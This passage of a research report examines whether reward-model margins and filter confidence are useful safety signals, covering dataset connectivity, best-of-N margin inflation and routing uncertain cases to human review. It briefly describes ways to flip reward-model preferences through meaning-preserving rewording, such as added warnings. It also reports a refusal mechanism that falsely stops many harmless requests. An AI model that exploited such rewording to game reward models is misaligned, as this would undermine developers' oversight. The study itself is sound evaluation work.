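| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave the smallest margins, so an operator who chose by margin alone would have ranked it last. But it gave better accuracy than the two safety-focused datasets, whose comparisons were less well connected to the test.

The evidence for the full theory is weaker. It comes from only four datasets, and the model trained on UltraFeedback had an advantage because it was tested on data from the same source. PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and a slightly smaller margin, but its accuracy was no lower. The table also reports the margins the models learned rather than the true margins, which the theorem is about. Another reward model supplied the "correct" preferences.

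### New preferences and harmless rewording

A reward model may also have to adapt to what a particular user wants. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested this with 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles. For each answer, they wrote a prompt that made it the most suitable of the four. One prompt asked for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asked for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

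Among 24 reward models, the highest accuracy was 70% on pairs, where guessing gives 50%, and 49% when picking the right answer out of four, where guessing gives 25%. The gap matters because developers often use reward models to choose the best of several answers.

A reward model's preference between two answers can also flip when their meaning stays the same. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes several ways to produce such flips. One is to have GPT-4o repeatedly replace the words that most affect each score with similar ones until the preference changes. Another is to add a general warning to the better answer and a general assurance of safety to the worse one. In one example, these additions reversed the model's preference between two answers about when the Declaration of Independence was signed, even though neither date had changed. The researchers searched for rewordings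 that would cause flips, so their examples do not show how often ordinary rewording causes them.

### When the margin becomes a training target

Training can enlarge reward margins without making the preferences more accurate. Developers often generate N answers to a prompt, pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) calculates what a reward model learns from such data.

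The formula is simplest when the rejected answer is a separate random draw. Let F be the share of possible answers that are no better than a given one. If no single answer is common, the best of N draws is that answer about N·F^(N−1) times as often as a single draw would be. The learned reward is the logarithm of this ratio, so the margin between A and B is approximately

(N − 1) · ln(F_A / F_B).

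Suppose A is better than 90% of answers and B is better than 50%. With N = 2, the margin is about 0.59, which corresponds to a preference probability of 64%. With N = 16, the margin is about 8.8, which corresponds to more than 99.9%. The answers are the same in both cases, so the larger margin reflects how the developer built the dataset, not the share of people who would prefer A.

In practice, the rejected answer usually comes from the same N candidates, so the better answer wins every comparison. Training can then keep lowering the loss by increasing the margins indefinitely, unless the model or training method limits them. The margins of ordinary classifiers grow in the same way once the classifiers fit their training data. Larger N also concentrates the chosen answers near the top of the quality range, which lowers connectivity. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a larger N when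 preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when they are plentiful.

Pham and colleagues retrained a filter and showed that a confidence score can stay meaningful when used as a training target. They trained the filter's confidence to match its measured reliability on other versions of the same case, so training could lower confidence as well as raise it. A loss that always rewards a larger margin doesn't push the margin down when the filter is unreliable.

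### Can margins direct human review?

A defender of margins can accept all these objections and reply that an imperfect signal that takes little compute is still useful if it sends the right cases to people. Hu's results support this for filters on familiar kinds of text. Hu asked general-purpose language models to label about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and measured the error rate after sending reviewers the half the models were least confident about.

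| Model | Errors, all items | Errors in the confident half | Share of errors sent to reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 4.4% | 84% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 8.4% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 12.0% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 24.7% | 62% |

Random selection would send reviewers 50% of the errors, so selecting by confidence helped in every case. It helped least with OLMo, although OLMo's calibration error of 0.127 was among the lowest. OLMo missed 54% of the harmful items, and nearly a quarter of its most confident decisions were wrong.

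Half of all texts is also far more than most services could review, and a new format can overload the reviewers. When Pham and colleagues left out the confidence penalty, the retrained filter handled only 34% to 42% of the cases in new formats itself and deferred the rest. With the penalty, it handled 73% to 78%. The version without the penalty was more accurate on the cases it kept, so the penalty mainly made the reviewers' workload manageable. Another option is to train a separate model to predict when a filter is wrong, as *CorrectGuard* (2026) does for filters whose internal workings are hidden.

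For refusals, human review is a better use of the margin than automatic blocking, because a reviewer could correct false stops. Park and colleagues tried stopping a response if refusing words had not become more likely than the alternatives within five tokens. This cut the share of harmful responses from 39.6% to 13.1% and stopped no plain harmless requests, but it stopped 46% of harmless requests written in the same format as disguised harmful ones. A stricter rule reduced these false stops to 12.6% but prevented fewer harmful responses.

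The case for using margins as a safety signal is weakest for reward models. A developer could ask people to recheck the pairs with the smallest margins, but the results on new preferences and rewording cover accuracy and flips and don't show whether the errors had small margins. Any threshold would also have to depend on how the developer collected the data, since the same two answers can have a margin of 0.59 or 8.8 depending on the method.

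A review queue based on small margins will also miss harmful texts that a filter confidently labels as harmless. To find these, an operator has to check a random sample of the texts that the filter passed with high confidence. If 20 out of 1,000 sampled texts are harmful, the estimated miss rate is 2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. At that rate, if a service passes a million texts a day with high confidence, about 20,000 harmful texts a day would never reach the queue. The operator would need a separate sample for each language and format, because a low rate in English conversations is weak evidence of a low rate in agent records or other languages.
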